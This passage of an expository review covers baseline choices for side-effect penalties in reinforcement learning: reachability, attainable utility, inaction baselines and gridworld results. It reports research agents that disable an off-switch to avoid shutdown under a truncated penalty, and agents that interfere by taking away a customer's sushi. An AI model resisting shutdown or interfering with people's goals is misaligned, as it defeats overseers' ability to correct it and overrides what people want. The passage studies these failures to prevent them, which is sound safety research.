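# Choosing the baseline for measuring irreversibility and lost options

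## How a rule for preserving options works, and why it needs a baseline

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent a reward function, a formula that scores what happens, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Designers can usually describe the task, but they find it much harder to list everything the agent should leave alone while doing it. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room has no reason to walk around a vase in its way. Researchers call damage such as a broken vase a side effect, and since about 2015 they have looked for general penalties that would discourage it without a long list of forbidden acts.

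Many of these penalties rest on the idea that an agent should keep options open. Breaking a vase removes options, since nobody can put flowers in it any more. But an option is lost only by comparison with a state of the world in which it was available. That state, real or hypothetical, is the baseline, and the agent's behaviour depends heavily on which baseline the designer picks.

### Why an agent would keep its options open

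The case for preserving options starts from the fact that designers make mistakes. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats writing a reward function as a repeated game. The designers supply a reward function, and the agent works out the behaviour that maximises it. The designers watch the agent and correct the function when they notice a mistake, and the agent then optimises the corrected version. The designers want a high score on the correct reward over the whole game, including the rounds in which the agent was optimising a faulty one.

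Suppose a factory robot has a slightly wrong reward function. If the error sends it to the wrong end of the building, the designers fix the function and lose a few minutes. But if the error leads it to break an expensive machine, the fix comes too late, because the corrected function may well reward making the widgets that the machine used to make.

The agent does not know the correct reward function, so it cannot single out the options that matter. *Conservative Agency* argues that serious damage tends to interfere with many objectives at once. Spilled paint gets in the way of every objective that involves a clean floor, and the broken machine could have made various kinds of widgets. An agent that protects its ability to pursue a broad, even arbitrary, set of objectives will therefore often protect its ability to pursue the correct one, without knowing anything about it.

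This is an empirical claim about how abilities are correlated, and it could fail in a world where they weren't. Turner and colleagues tested it in 2019 on gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of cells through which an agent moves one step at a time. They gave the agent extra, randomly generated goals. They reasoned that if abilities were unrelated, it would take an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects", but five were enough. This is good evidence for the correlation in worlds containing a crate or a vase and perhaps one human, but much weaker evidence for it in settings as complex as a factory.

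Another argument for the same policy applies even if the designer has made no mistake. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) observe that people will probably want the agent to do other jobs in the same place afterwards. They model the current task as the first of two, and nobody resets the environment in between. The agent does not know the second task, so it treats every possible goal state as equally likely. If it breaks the vase now, it will earn nothing on any later task that involves the vase.

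### Task reward minus a penalty

Nearly all of the formal work uses a Markov decision process, a model of a world that moves in steps. At each step the world is in some state and the agent takes an action. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every situation the agent may face. The discount, a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, multiplies the value of a reward $n$ steps away by $\gamma^n$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away is worth about a third of an immediate one. These models usually include a no-op, written $\varnothing$, the action designated as doing nothing.

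Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, put most of the existing proposals into a single form:

$$r(s_t) = r_{\text{task}}(s_t) - \lambda \, d(s_t; s'_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual state at step $t$ and $s'_t$ is the baseline. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how much that number matters relative to the task.

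*Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) first separated the baseline from the deviation measure. Earlier methods each used one particular pairing of the two. Since a designer can combine any baseline with any deviation measure, a researcher who sees an agent misbehave can ask which one is at fault. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds a world model as another component, because an agent often has to predict both the results of its action and the state it will compare them with.

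A penalty on irreversible acts is less simple than a flat ban, but it allows trade-offs. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example in 2018 of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Because breaking eggs is irreversible, a ban would rule out the omelette however much anybody wanted it. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can exceed the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking straight through a vase isn't worth the penalty for breaking it.

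The agent's behavior depends on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is too small, the agent ignores the penalty, and if it is too large, the agent does nothing. Turner and colleagues suggest reading $\lambda$, loosely, as the designer's belief about how far the task reward might be wrong. In a 2018 gridworld where the agent had to push a box out of its way, an agent with the kind of penalty Krakovna and colleagues proposed took the careful route for every weight between 0.05 and 2. Such a wide range may not work elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues point out that a designer who starts with a high weight and lowers it in fixed steps may go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm.

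A rule that rewards an agent for preserving options needs a baseline to determine which lost options count against the agent. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues examines a version without a baseline, in which the agent earns a bonus for every future task it could still complete. When a human eats a meal, all future tasks involving that food become impossible, so the agent can raise its bonus by taking the food away. This is interference, which means preventing changes the agent did not cause only because they would count against it. The paper's remedy is to compare the agent with a reference agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing, and to ignore tasks that the reference agent could not complete either.

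*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) addresses a related problem and also uses a baseline, but for a different purpose. It defines a "baseline value" as the value attained if nobody deploys the agent, and counts any performance below it as detrimental. This value is measured by the designer's true preferences. A side-effect penalty has to work without access to those preferences, so it measures change in what remains possible.

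### Formulas for the deviation

The basic quantity is reachability, which expresses how surely, and if discounted how quickly, the agent can get from one state to another by the best available policy:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. When $\gamma = 0.9$, a state that the agent can reach with certainty in three steps has reachability $0.729$. The agent's current state has reachability 1, and a state it can never reach has reachability 0. The undiscounted version uses only the highest probability of ever arriving, $\max_\pi P(N_\pi(x;y) < \infty)$, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic world. It therefore counts only permanent losses, while the discounted version also counts changes that take a long time to undo.

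The most direct penalty is unreachability, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

An undiscounted penalty for making the baseline state unreachable has a serious flaw: it doesn't increase with further damage once that state is out of reach. Suppose the baseline is a room with a hundred intact vases. When the agent breaks one, it can never restore the room to that state, so the penalty is 1. If it then breaks the other ninety-nine, the penalty is still 1. An agent whose task requires a single irreversible act would therefore have no further reason to be careful. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example in 2020 that breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire would receive the same penalty.

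Relative reachability repairs this by looking at all states instead of only the baseline. For each state $x$ in the set of states $S$, it asks how much harder $x$ is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; x) - R(s_t; x),\, 0\big)$$

With two vases there are four states: both intact, only the left one broken, only the right one broken, and both broken. An agent that can break vases but not mend them can reach all four from the intact room. After it breaks the left vase it can reach two, so the undiscounted penalty is $2/4$. After it breaks both it can reach one, and the penalty is $3/4$. (The 2018 paper adds up the losses without dividing, which gives 2 and 3.)

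The same count for $k$ broken vases gives a penalty of $1 - 2^{-k}$. The penalty rises with every vase, but each one adds only half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds about a thousandth. So relative reachability only partly fixes the insensitivity to magnitude. An agent that has already broken nine vases would break a tenth for a very small gain in task reward. This happens because the penalty counts all states equally. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 that later versions weight states by importance, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

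Attainable utility replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $r_1, \dots, r_n$, which need not include the correct one. For each of them, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect to collect if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and from then on did whatever was best for $r_i$. The penalty in *Conservative Agency* is

$$d_{AU}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s, a) - Q_i(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

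which the paper then normally divides by $\sum_i Q_i(s, \varnothing)$, so that the result does not depend on the units of the auxiliary rewards. In this form a particular comparison, with doing nothing now, is already built in. It is easy to take out again. Lindner and colleagues give a general formula that works with any baseline:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{i} w_i \, f\big(V_i(s'_t) - V_i(s_t)\big)$$

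$V_i(s)$ is the best the agent could do on goal $i$ starting from state $s$, $w_i$ is the weight of that goal, and $f$ determines what kind of difference counts. Relative reachability is the case in which the goals are to reach each possible state, and all weights are equal. The general formula also lets a designer control how steeply the penalty rises. For example, with one equally weighted goal per vase, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is a hundred times the penalty for breaking one.

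*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility to an agent that cannot observe the true state and has only a probabilistic belief about it. The penalty is the average absolute change in the expected value of the auxiliary goals between the agent's current belief and its belief after acting. The "do nothing" in this comparison is a hypothetical action that leaves the world exactly as it is, and the agent cannot actually take it.

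### Counting losses only, or gains as well

The function $f$ comes in two main versions. A truncated penalty, as in relative reachability, uses $\max(\cdot, 0)$ and counts only losses relative to the baseline. An absolute penalty, as in attainable utility, uses $|\cdot|$ and counts gains as well. If the agent could achieve 0.4 on some goal from the baseline and 0.9 from the actual state, the truncated penalty for that goal is 0 and the absolute one is 0.5.

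Turner and colleagues argue for an absolute penalty, which counts an agent's gains in ability as well as its losses, because designers must also remain able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent would be shut down if it did nothing. Hiding in the factory would then improve its prospects on almost every goal, and a truncated penalty, which counts only losses, would not discourage it from hiding. In a 2019 gridworld built around an off-switch, an agent with an absolute penalty accepted shutdown, while an otherwise identical agent with a truncated penalty disabled the switch.

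The objection to absolute penalties is that they also discourage good surprises. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent running a chemical plant that discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide alongside its work at no cost. We would want the agent to do this, but a penalty on impact would discourage it. They concede that such opportunities may be rare. Where the agent might be shut down, the off-switch case seems to matter more than this one, but it supports penalising gains in the agent's own power and hardly supports penalising every improvement in the world.

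### A vase on a conveyor belt

A small example, adapted from a conveyor-belt scenario in the 2018 paper, lets us compare baselines by hand. A vase has three possible states: on a moving belt (B), safe on a table (T), or broken (X).

- From B, doing nothing leads to X, because the vase falls off the end of the belt. Rescuing the vase leads to T.
- From T, doing nothing leaves the vase at T. Putting it back leads to B.
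- X is permanent, whatever the agent does.

The reachability of each state from each other state follows directly from these transitions.

| From | To B | To T | To X |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ |
| T | $\gamma$ | 1 | $\gamma^2$ |
| X | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Getting from T to X takes two steps, since the agent must put the vase back and then let it fall. Without discounting, every entry in the rows for B and T becomes 1 because the agent can reach all three states from either one. From X it can reach only X.

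Suppose the vase is broken. If the baseline is B or T, the agent has lost access to two of the three states, and the undiscounted relative reachability penalty is $2/3$. If the baseline is X, the penalty is 0. Now suppose the vase is safe on the table. If the baseline is B or T, there is no penalty. If the baseline is X, the truncated penalty is again 0, but the absolute version of the measure gives $2/3$, because B and T are available in the actual state and would not have been in the baseline. Whether a broken or rescued vase is penalized therefore depends on the baseline as well as the deviation measure.

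The literature offers three main candidates for the state that goes into the formula:

- The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began to act, $s_0$.
- The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in had the agent done nothing since the start.
- The stepwise baseline is the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing in place of its latest action only.

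Each of them needs a list of the states the world can be in, which comes from the agent's model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the word ontology for an agent's model of its environment, over whose states a designer may specify goals. More exactly, it is the set of objects, properties and states that the model uses to describe the world. The ontology of the belt example contains one vase and three conditions it can be in. A finer model might divide "broken" into "broken in two" and "shattered", both permanent and both conditions the agent could bring about while the vase is on the belt. A shattered vase would then cut off three states out of four, and its penalty against a baseline of B would rise from $2/3$ to $3/4$, even though nothing in the room had changed.

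## Measuring from the starting state

With the starting-state baseline, the agent compares every later state with a record of $s_0$, so $s'_t = s_0$ throughout. The agent does not have to forecast what would have happened without it, and the designer does not have to define what doing nothing means. Researchers used this baseline before work on side effects began, mainly to stop robots from getting stuck while they learned.

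### Keeping a way back

A learning agent has to explore, and most exploration algorithms assume that it can get from any state to any other, so it can eventually recover from every mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that this is rarely true of physical systems. A crashed helicopter cannot recover by itself, and a sensible skier avoids valleys that have no lift.

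They proposed that the agent should always be likely to get home. Suppose somebody recalls the agent at a random time $T$. A way of exploring is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r)\big] \geq \delta$$

The average covers both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about how the world works. The agent has to use one return policy for all the worlds it considers possible. If it is sure that one of two routes leads back but cannot tell which, it should not set out.

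Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so Moldovan and Abbeel enforced a stricter condition that is easier to compute. They tested it on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km patch of Mars, where the rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Without the condition, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With $\delta = 0.98$, it learned more than twice as much about the terrain as it did without the condition, measured by the reduction in entropy, and with $\delta = 0.70$ about eleven times as much. The condition helped the rover explore because the main danger was getting stuck.

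Their algorithm also resets "home" to the rover's current position before each step. When $\delta = 1$ this makes no difference, since a rover that can undo each step can undo all of them. When $\delta$ is lower, the small risks of not being able to undo each step can compound, and the rover may become unable to return to its original starting point.

The agent can also learn through practice to return to its starting state. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy earns reward for returning to states typical of the start. Before taking an action, the agent checks the value the reset policy assigns to that action. If a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, this value estimates the probability of getting back. When the value falls below a threshold, the agent drops the action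 and the reset policy takes over. A person restores the environment only if the reset policy has repeatedly failed.

In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without making the task take longer to solve. A simulated robot learning to push a puck eventually did as well as an ordinary learner with half as many manual resets. A simulated runner on a cliff needed about a tenth as many as an ordinary learner, and ended up with a higher reward because it spent less time at the bottom.

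Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, so breaking a wine glass counts the same as pushing a block out of reach. The agent also cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been stuck in that state or a similar one. The later paper *When to Ask for Help* considers an agent that may not recognize that it has done something irreversible, such as knocking an object off a table. The agent has to learn to detect such states while asking as few questions as possible.

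There is a good theoretical reason to keep the start within reach. Suppose the agent can certainly return to $s_0$ in $k$ steps, and no reward is negative. Whatever the correct goal turns out to be, the agent can go back and do what it would have done from the start, so

$$V(s_t) \geq \gamma^k V(s_0)$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the agent can return to the starting state $s_0$ in ten steps, it has lost at most about 10% of what it could have achieved on any goal. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments* proves that keeping the initial state reachable bounds the loss of true value, but adds that irreversible dynamics often make this impossible. Returning to $s_0$ means restoring the whole state, including everything that people and natural processes have changed since.

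### A vase, a plate of sushi and a clock

In the conveyor-belt example, the vase is on the belt (B) when the agent begins, so B remains the baseline throughout. Without discounting, the penalty is therefore $2/3$ if the vase breaks and zero if the agent rescues it. This penalty, scaled by $\lambda$, applies at every step, so with $n$ steps left after the fall the total is $2\lambda n/3$. With $\lambda = 1$ and 20 steps left, the agent would give up as much as 13 units of task reward to save the vase, whether or not anyone wanted it saved.

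Discounting changes the penalties but hardly affects the agent's choice. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a vase on the table incurs a penalty of $(1-\gamma^2)/3 \approx 0.06$ per step and a broken one $(1+\gamma)/3 \approx 0.63$. Discounting also lets an idle agent lower its total penalty by repeatedly putting the vase back on the belt and taking it off again, because a vase on the belt incurs no penalty.

Saving a vase seems like good behaviour, but suppose the object is instead a plate of sushi that a customer at the end of the belt is waiting to eat. The states are now "on the belt", "off the belt" and "eaten", with the same transitions as before. The penalty is $2/3$ for letting the customer eat the sushi and 0 for taking the plate away. The states and transitions contain no information about what the customer wants.

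This is interference, since the agent had no part in the change it prevents. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues built a gridworld to test for it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018, revised 2019). The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there equally fast with or without touching the sushi. Agents with no penalty usually left the sushi alone, but agents with a starting-state baseline took it off the belt, whether the penalty used relative reachability or attainable utility.

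The simple unreachability penalty did not cause interference, but only because the exact starting arrangement was out of reach whatever the agent did. The penalty therefore stayed at its maximum and gave the agent no reason to prefer either course. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld. She also said that for a while she had only the example, and that it took longer to find a relatively formal definition of interference.

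The agent may also interfere with reversible changes. If the description of the world includes the hands of a clock that started at noon, and the penalty is the difference between the current and starting features, then the penalty grows as the hands move away from noon. The agent can reduce it by stopping the clock. Undiscounted reachability avoids this problem because the hands of a running clock will return to noon. But if the description also includes a calendar, states with earlier dates can never be reached again. Relative reachability then counts one more group of lost states each day, and an agent able to pause the calendar would reduce its penalty by doing so.

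Naiff and Goel set the starting-state baseline aside in their review because such stagnation does not seem desirable to them in the real world. The baseline is still reasonable where the agent is the only source of change, as in an empty workshop. It also works when the agent's task is to prevent the change, such as by rescuing the vase.

### The starting state as evidence of what people want

The best argument for measuring from the start is that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, give the example of household chores, which change a home in ways its owner wants, while most other possible changes to the home are not very desirable. Lindner and colleagues argue similarly for treating a penalty on large changes as a rough substitute for preferences the designer never wrote down.

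If this is right, the starting state matters because it is evidence about people's preferences, and an agent could use that evidence without trying to hold everything still. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, developed an algorithm that does this, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for some number of steps before the robot arrived. Her preferences are a set of weights $\theta$ on features of the world, such as the number of broken vases, and she usually but not always chooses the best action for them. For any candidate $\theta$, the algorithm works out how likely she was to leave the world as the robot found it:

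$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It then looks for the weights that make $s_0$ most likely, taking into account a prior over the weights. If a careless person would probably have broken the vase by now, an intact vase suggests that Alice was careful. The robot then adds the inferred preferences to the task its designer specified.

In 2019, Shah and colleagues compared this method with three others on a set of gridworlds. In the table, "yes" means the robot behaved as its designer would have wanted.

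| Test | Stated task only | Penalty for any change from $s_0$ | Relative reachability, compared with doing nothing | Inference from $s_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Apples to harvest, no stated task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Train needs a battery, stated in the task | Yes | Only with a small penalty | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
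| Train needs a battery, not stated | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vase far from Alice's route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The toy train example is a version of the clock example. A train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that minimised change from the start broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays in one place. The inference method gave the train's position no weight, because no preference about it would have helped explain what the robot found, but it did infer that Alice disliked broken trains.

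In the last test, however, the robot walked through the vase. Alice had no reason to go near it, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from the fact that it was intact. This result depended on the robot knowing where Alice had started. When the robot treated every starting point as equally likely, it considered routes on which she would have broken the vase, and so it avoided the vase.

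The method also needs hand-written features and a correct model of how the world changes, since the robot cannot tell from a single snapshot which parts of the world people created. The result also depends on how long the robot assumes Alice has been acting. If it thinks she spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concludes that she doesn't much care about apples.

Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments because it relies on the starting state. The toy train example is evidence against that, but the change there had little to do with anything Alice wanted. The sushi example would probably be harder, because a plate of sushi that a customer could have eaten but hasn't yet may look much like a vase that somebody has taken care not to break.

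So the argument from people's arrangements is strong for things they have put in place and looked after, but fails for anything they have started and not finished. It also fails where they lacked the means to get what they wanted. A leaking roof is part of the starting state, but its owner may have been unable to afford the repair. People also keep rearranging the world while an agent runs, so the record of $s_0$ becomes outdated.

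Penalizing all large changes from the starting state is sometimes safer than inferring people's preferences. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people need but did not put there. Their algorithm would therefore not infer that anybody wants it. An agent penalized for all large changes would leave the oxygen alone, even without knowing why it mattered.

### Comparing with the previous state

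An obvious way to keep the baseline current is to update it at every step, so that $s'_t = s_{t-1}$. In the belt example, the agent then receives a penalty of $2/3$ only once, on the step when the vase falls. After that, the broken vase is part of the baseline and adds no further penalty. The agent still has an incentive to interfere, though a weaker one, because it would give up as much as $2\lambda/3$ of task reward to keep the sushi from the customer.

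Some penalties that look like step-by-step comparisons turn out to be comparisons with the start. Let $D(s, s_0)$ be a distance from the starting state, and charge the agent at each step for any increase in it, with a refund for any decrease. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \big[D(s_t, s_0) - D(s_{t-1}, s_0)\big] = D(s_n, s_0)$$

*All's Well That Ends Well* studies penalties based on a distance between states and proves that their total size depends only on the agent's final impact. Naiff and Goel describe a feature-based penalty with the same property. Such a penalty allows an agent to make a mess if it cleans up before the end, but also gives it a reason to undo changes other people made.

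Rohin Shah has defended the previous state as the natural baseline for a different purpose, to explain what people experience as impact. In his account, news feels impactful when it changes how good people expect their future to be, so the comparison is with what they expected a moment ago. Somebody who knew exactly what would happen would never feel any impact, however dramatic the events.

This is plausible as psychology, but a penalty needs to measure only the agent's share of what happened. Suppose one stranger on a bus treads on a passenger's foot and another steals the passenger's wallet. A comparison with the state before the ride counts both harms. To measure the harm the first stranger caused, we have to compare the ride with one on which that stranger did nothing and the wallet was still stolen. Shah did not claim that his baseline would be the best one for preventing catastrophes.

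Alex Turner raised another problem in a comment on Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020). He said he liked comparing with the current state, but that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. In the current state the agent can keep running and pursue any of its auxiliary goals, but once it is shut down it can pursue none of them. Accepting shutdown therefore counts as a very large change. Switching from an absolute to a truncated penalty does not help, because a truncated penalty still counts losses.

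The same reasoning should apply to the starting-state baseline, since the agent was also running at the start. But when Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in 2019, all their agents using it left the off-switch alone. They suggested this was probably because disabling the switch was itself irreversible. Turner and colleagues ran the comparison separately. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, which summarises both sets of experiments, reports that the results differed only for the starting-state baseline in the off-switch gridworld.

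## Measuring from the world without the agent's actions

An agent that compares the world with its starting state answers for everything that has changed since, whoever changed it. The inaction baseline avoids this by letting the comparison state change too. To compute it at step $t$, the agent works out where $t$ no-ops in a row would have led from $s_0$:

$$s'_0 = s_0, \qquad s'_{k+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid s'_k, \varnothing)$$

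Here $p$ gives the probabilities of the next state. In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the baseline is a single state. Naiff and Goel point out that it is a random variable when chance plays a part.

In an AXRP interview, Krakovna credited the idea to a 2017 paper on low-impact AI by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. They imagined a world in which nobody ever switches the agent on, but most later work uses repeated no-ops.

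The agent needs to know what follows from doing nothing in each state and how many steps have passed, since the world after five no-ops may differ from the world after fifty. Standard learning methods assume that reward depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include the step count. Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested two ways to avoid this in 2020. The agent could draw one state at random from the do-nothing forecast and keep it as a fixed baseline. Or it could receive a single penalty at the start, based on comparing a forecast of its whole plan with a forecast of inaction, but that requires a complete model of the world.

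In the sushi version of the belt example, the customer eats the sushi if the agent does nothing, so the baseline is "eaten" from the first step onwards. When the customer eats, the actual state matches the baseline and the penalty is zero, so the agent gains nothing by taking the plate away. In the 2019 gridworld, Krakovna and colleagues got near-optimal behaviour from every deviation measure they paired with this baseline.

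With no discounting, if the agent takes the plate, the absolute penalty is $2/3$ per step and the truncated penalty is zero. So the truncated penalty removes the reason to interfere, but it doesn't discourage an agent from knocking the plate off the belt if the plate is in the way.

The agent also loses its reason to rescue a vase that nobody asked it to rescue. A commenter on Krakovna's post asked whether a penalty should depend on how good or bad the default is. She replied that if nobody deploys the agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death is not part of the agent's impact. The baseline describes what happens by default, and describing what ought to happen would need human input for each environment, which these methods try to avoid.

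### When an agent has a reason to interfere

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues turned the sushi example into a formal definition. It starts from a baseline policy $\pi'$, which represents the default course of action, such as always choosing the no-op. Now take the task away by setting its reward to zero everywhere. The agent collects only the auxiliary reward $r_{\text{aux}}$, the extra term that is meant to prevent side effects. (A penalty is a negative auxiliary reward.) Following a policy $\pi$ is then worth

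$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\right]$$

There is an interference incentive if some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ does better than the default:

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$$

An agent should depart from the default only for the sake of its task, so an agent without a task should have no reason to depart from it.

The future-task bonus fails this test when it is used without a baseline. Future task $i$ is to reach the goal state $g_i$, and its probability is $F(i)$. If the best policy for the task takes $N_i(s)$ steps from state $s$, the bonus is

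$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta \, D(s) \sum_i F(i) \, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

The weight $\beta$ sets how much future tasks count. $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in $s$ and $1-\gamma$ otherwise, because the method treats $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the current task ends at any given step.

The paper's smallest example has two states. In $x_0$, action $a$ leads to $x_1$ and action $b$ leaves the world in $x_0$. No action leads from $x_1$ back to $x_0$. The baseline policy always chooses $a$. We can think of $x_0$ as a meal on the table and $x_1$ as the empty plate. Somebody will eat the meal unless the agent steps in.

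From $x_0$ the agent can complete task 0 at once and task 1 in one step. From $x_1$ it can complete only task 1. Both policies earn the same bonus at the first step, $r_{\text{aux}}(x_0)$, and after that their values differ:

$$W_{\pi'}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta F(1)$$

$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(x_0) = r_{\text{aux}}(x_0) + \gamma\beta\big(F(0) + \gamma F(1)\big)$$

The agent therefore does better by interfering whenever

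$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and two equally likely tasks, this requires only that $0.5 > 0.005$. For $\beta = 1$, guarding the meal is worth 0.995 and letting somebody eat it is worth about 0.505. The incentive to guard the meal disappears only if the task that needs an empty plate is at least a hundred times as likely as the task that needs the meal. A designer who treats the future tasks as equally likely because they are unknown will get an agent that interferes.

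### Adding a reference agent

The 2020 paper removes the incentive by comparing the agent with a reference agent that has followed the baseline policy. After $t$ steps the real agent is in state $s_t$ and the reference agent is in $s'_t$. The method draws a future task and imagines both agents heading for its goal by the best route. If one of them arrives first, it waits, and the real agent earns the reward only when both are there. If $M_i$ is the number of steps until the slower of the two arrives, task $i$ is now worth

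$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{M_i}\right], \qquad \text{where } M_i = \max\{N_i(s'_t),\, N_i(s_t)\}$$

The real agent earns no reward for a task that the reference agent can never complete. On every other task, it can earn no more than it would have by following the default.

In the two-state example, the reference agent moves to $x_1$ after one step and can no longer complete task 0. If the real agent guards the meal, it gets nothing for keeping task 0 available and has to wait one step longer for task 1. With the same numbers as before, guarding the meal is now worth 0.500, just below the 0.505 for leaving it alone.

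The general proof for deterministic worlds follows the same reasoning. Let the real agent need $n$ steps to reach a goal and the reference agent $n'$. Since $\max(n, n')$ cannot be smaller than $n'$,

$$\gamma^{\max(n,n')} \leq \gamma^{n'}$$

An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so for this agent the two sides are equal. If we add up all the tasks and steps, no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy. The method also produces the same incentives as truncated relative reachability here, because the loss on each goal is

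$$\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n,\, 0) = \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n,n')}$$

and the agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$.

In a deterministic world, an agent that does nothing stays at the inaction baseline. The unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility penalties are all zero when the current state matches the baseline and never negative otherwise, so no policy can have a lower penalty than doing nothing. This guarantee applies to an agent at the start with no task, but it doesn't cover what an agent will do once a task has moved it away from the baseline.

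### Results in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on deterministic gridworlds. The sushi world tests for interference, and the others test for side effects. In one of these, a vase stands on the shortest path, and in another, the shortest path involves pushing a box into a corner. Two more contain boxes and coins, and the agent can collect the coins faster by leaving boxes stuck against walls. Collecting a coin removes it, so even a careful agent has to do something irreversible.

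The agents learned by trial and error, mostly over 50,000 episodes, and estimated their bonus from a sample of ten possible future tasks. They had no forecast of what would happen if they did nothing, so they predicted it from their own experience of the no-op and assumed that nothing would change in states where they had not yet tried it. The experimenters used the largest $\beta$ that still let the agent earn its full task reward.

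An exact calculation needs a value for every pair of states and ran out of memory in the largest world. The experimenters therefore also trained a small neural network to estimate how well the agent could reach a given goal from a given state. For these agents, they accepted 90% of the full task reward. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes.

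| Auxiliary reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not available |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not available |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
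| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

Adding the baseline reduced interference from 1 to 0 for the exact agents and from 0.64 to 0.05 for those using the network. It made no difference in the other worlds, where nothing changes unless the agent acts. The agents using the network were less reliable at preventing side effects. In the largest world, they left about one box stuck per episode, compared with three for an agent with no auxiliary reward.

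This is good evidence that the baseline works as the theory predicts, but the interference result comes from a single small world. The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Krakovna and colleagues raised further doubts. One objected that the method needs an optimal policy for every possible goal, and that a designer who had all of those would probably also have one that avoids side effects. The same reviewer wondered whether an agent would ever cook eggs for breakfast if somebody might want them for a cake later. The choice of $\beta$ partly answers this, since it ensures that the agent still does its task. Another reviewer pointed out that a robot in a museum would need a future task for each statue it should avoid, so ten sampled tasks would not cover many statues.

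### When chance plays a part

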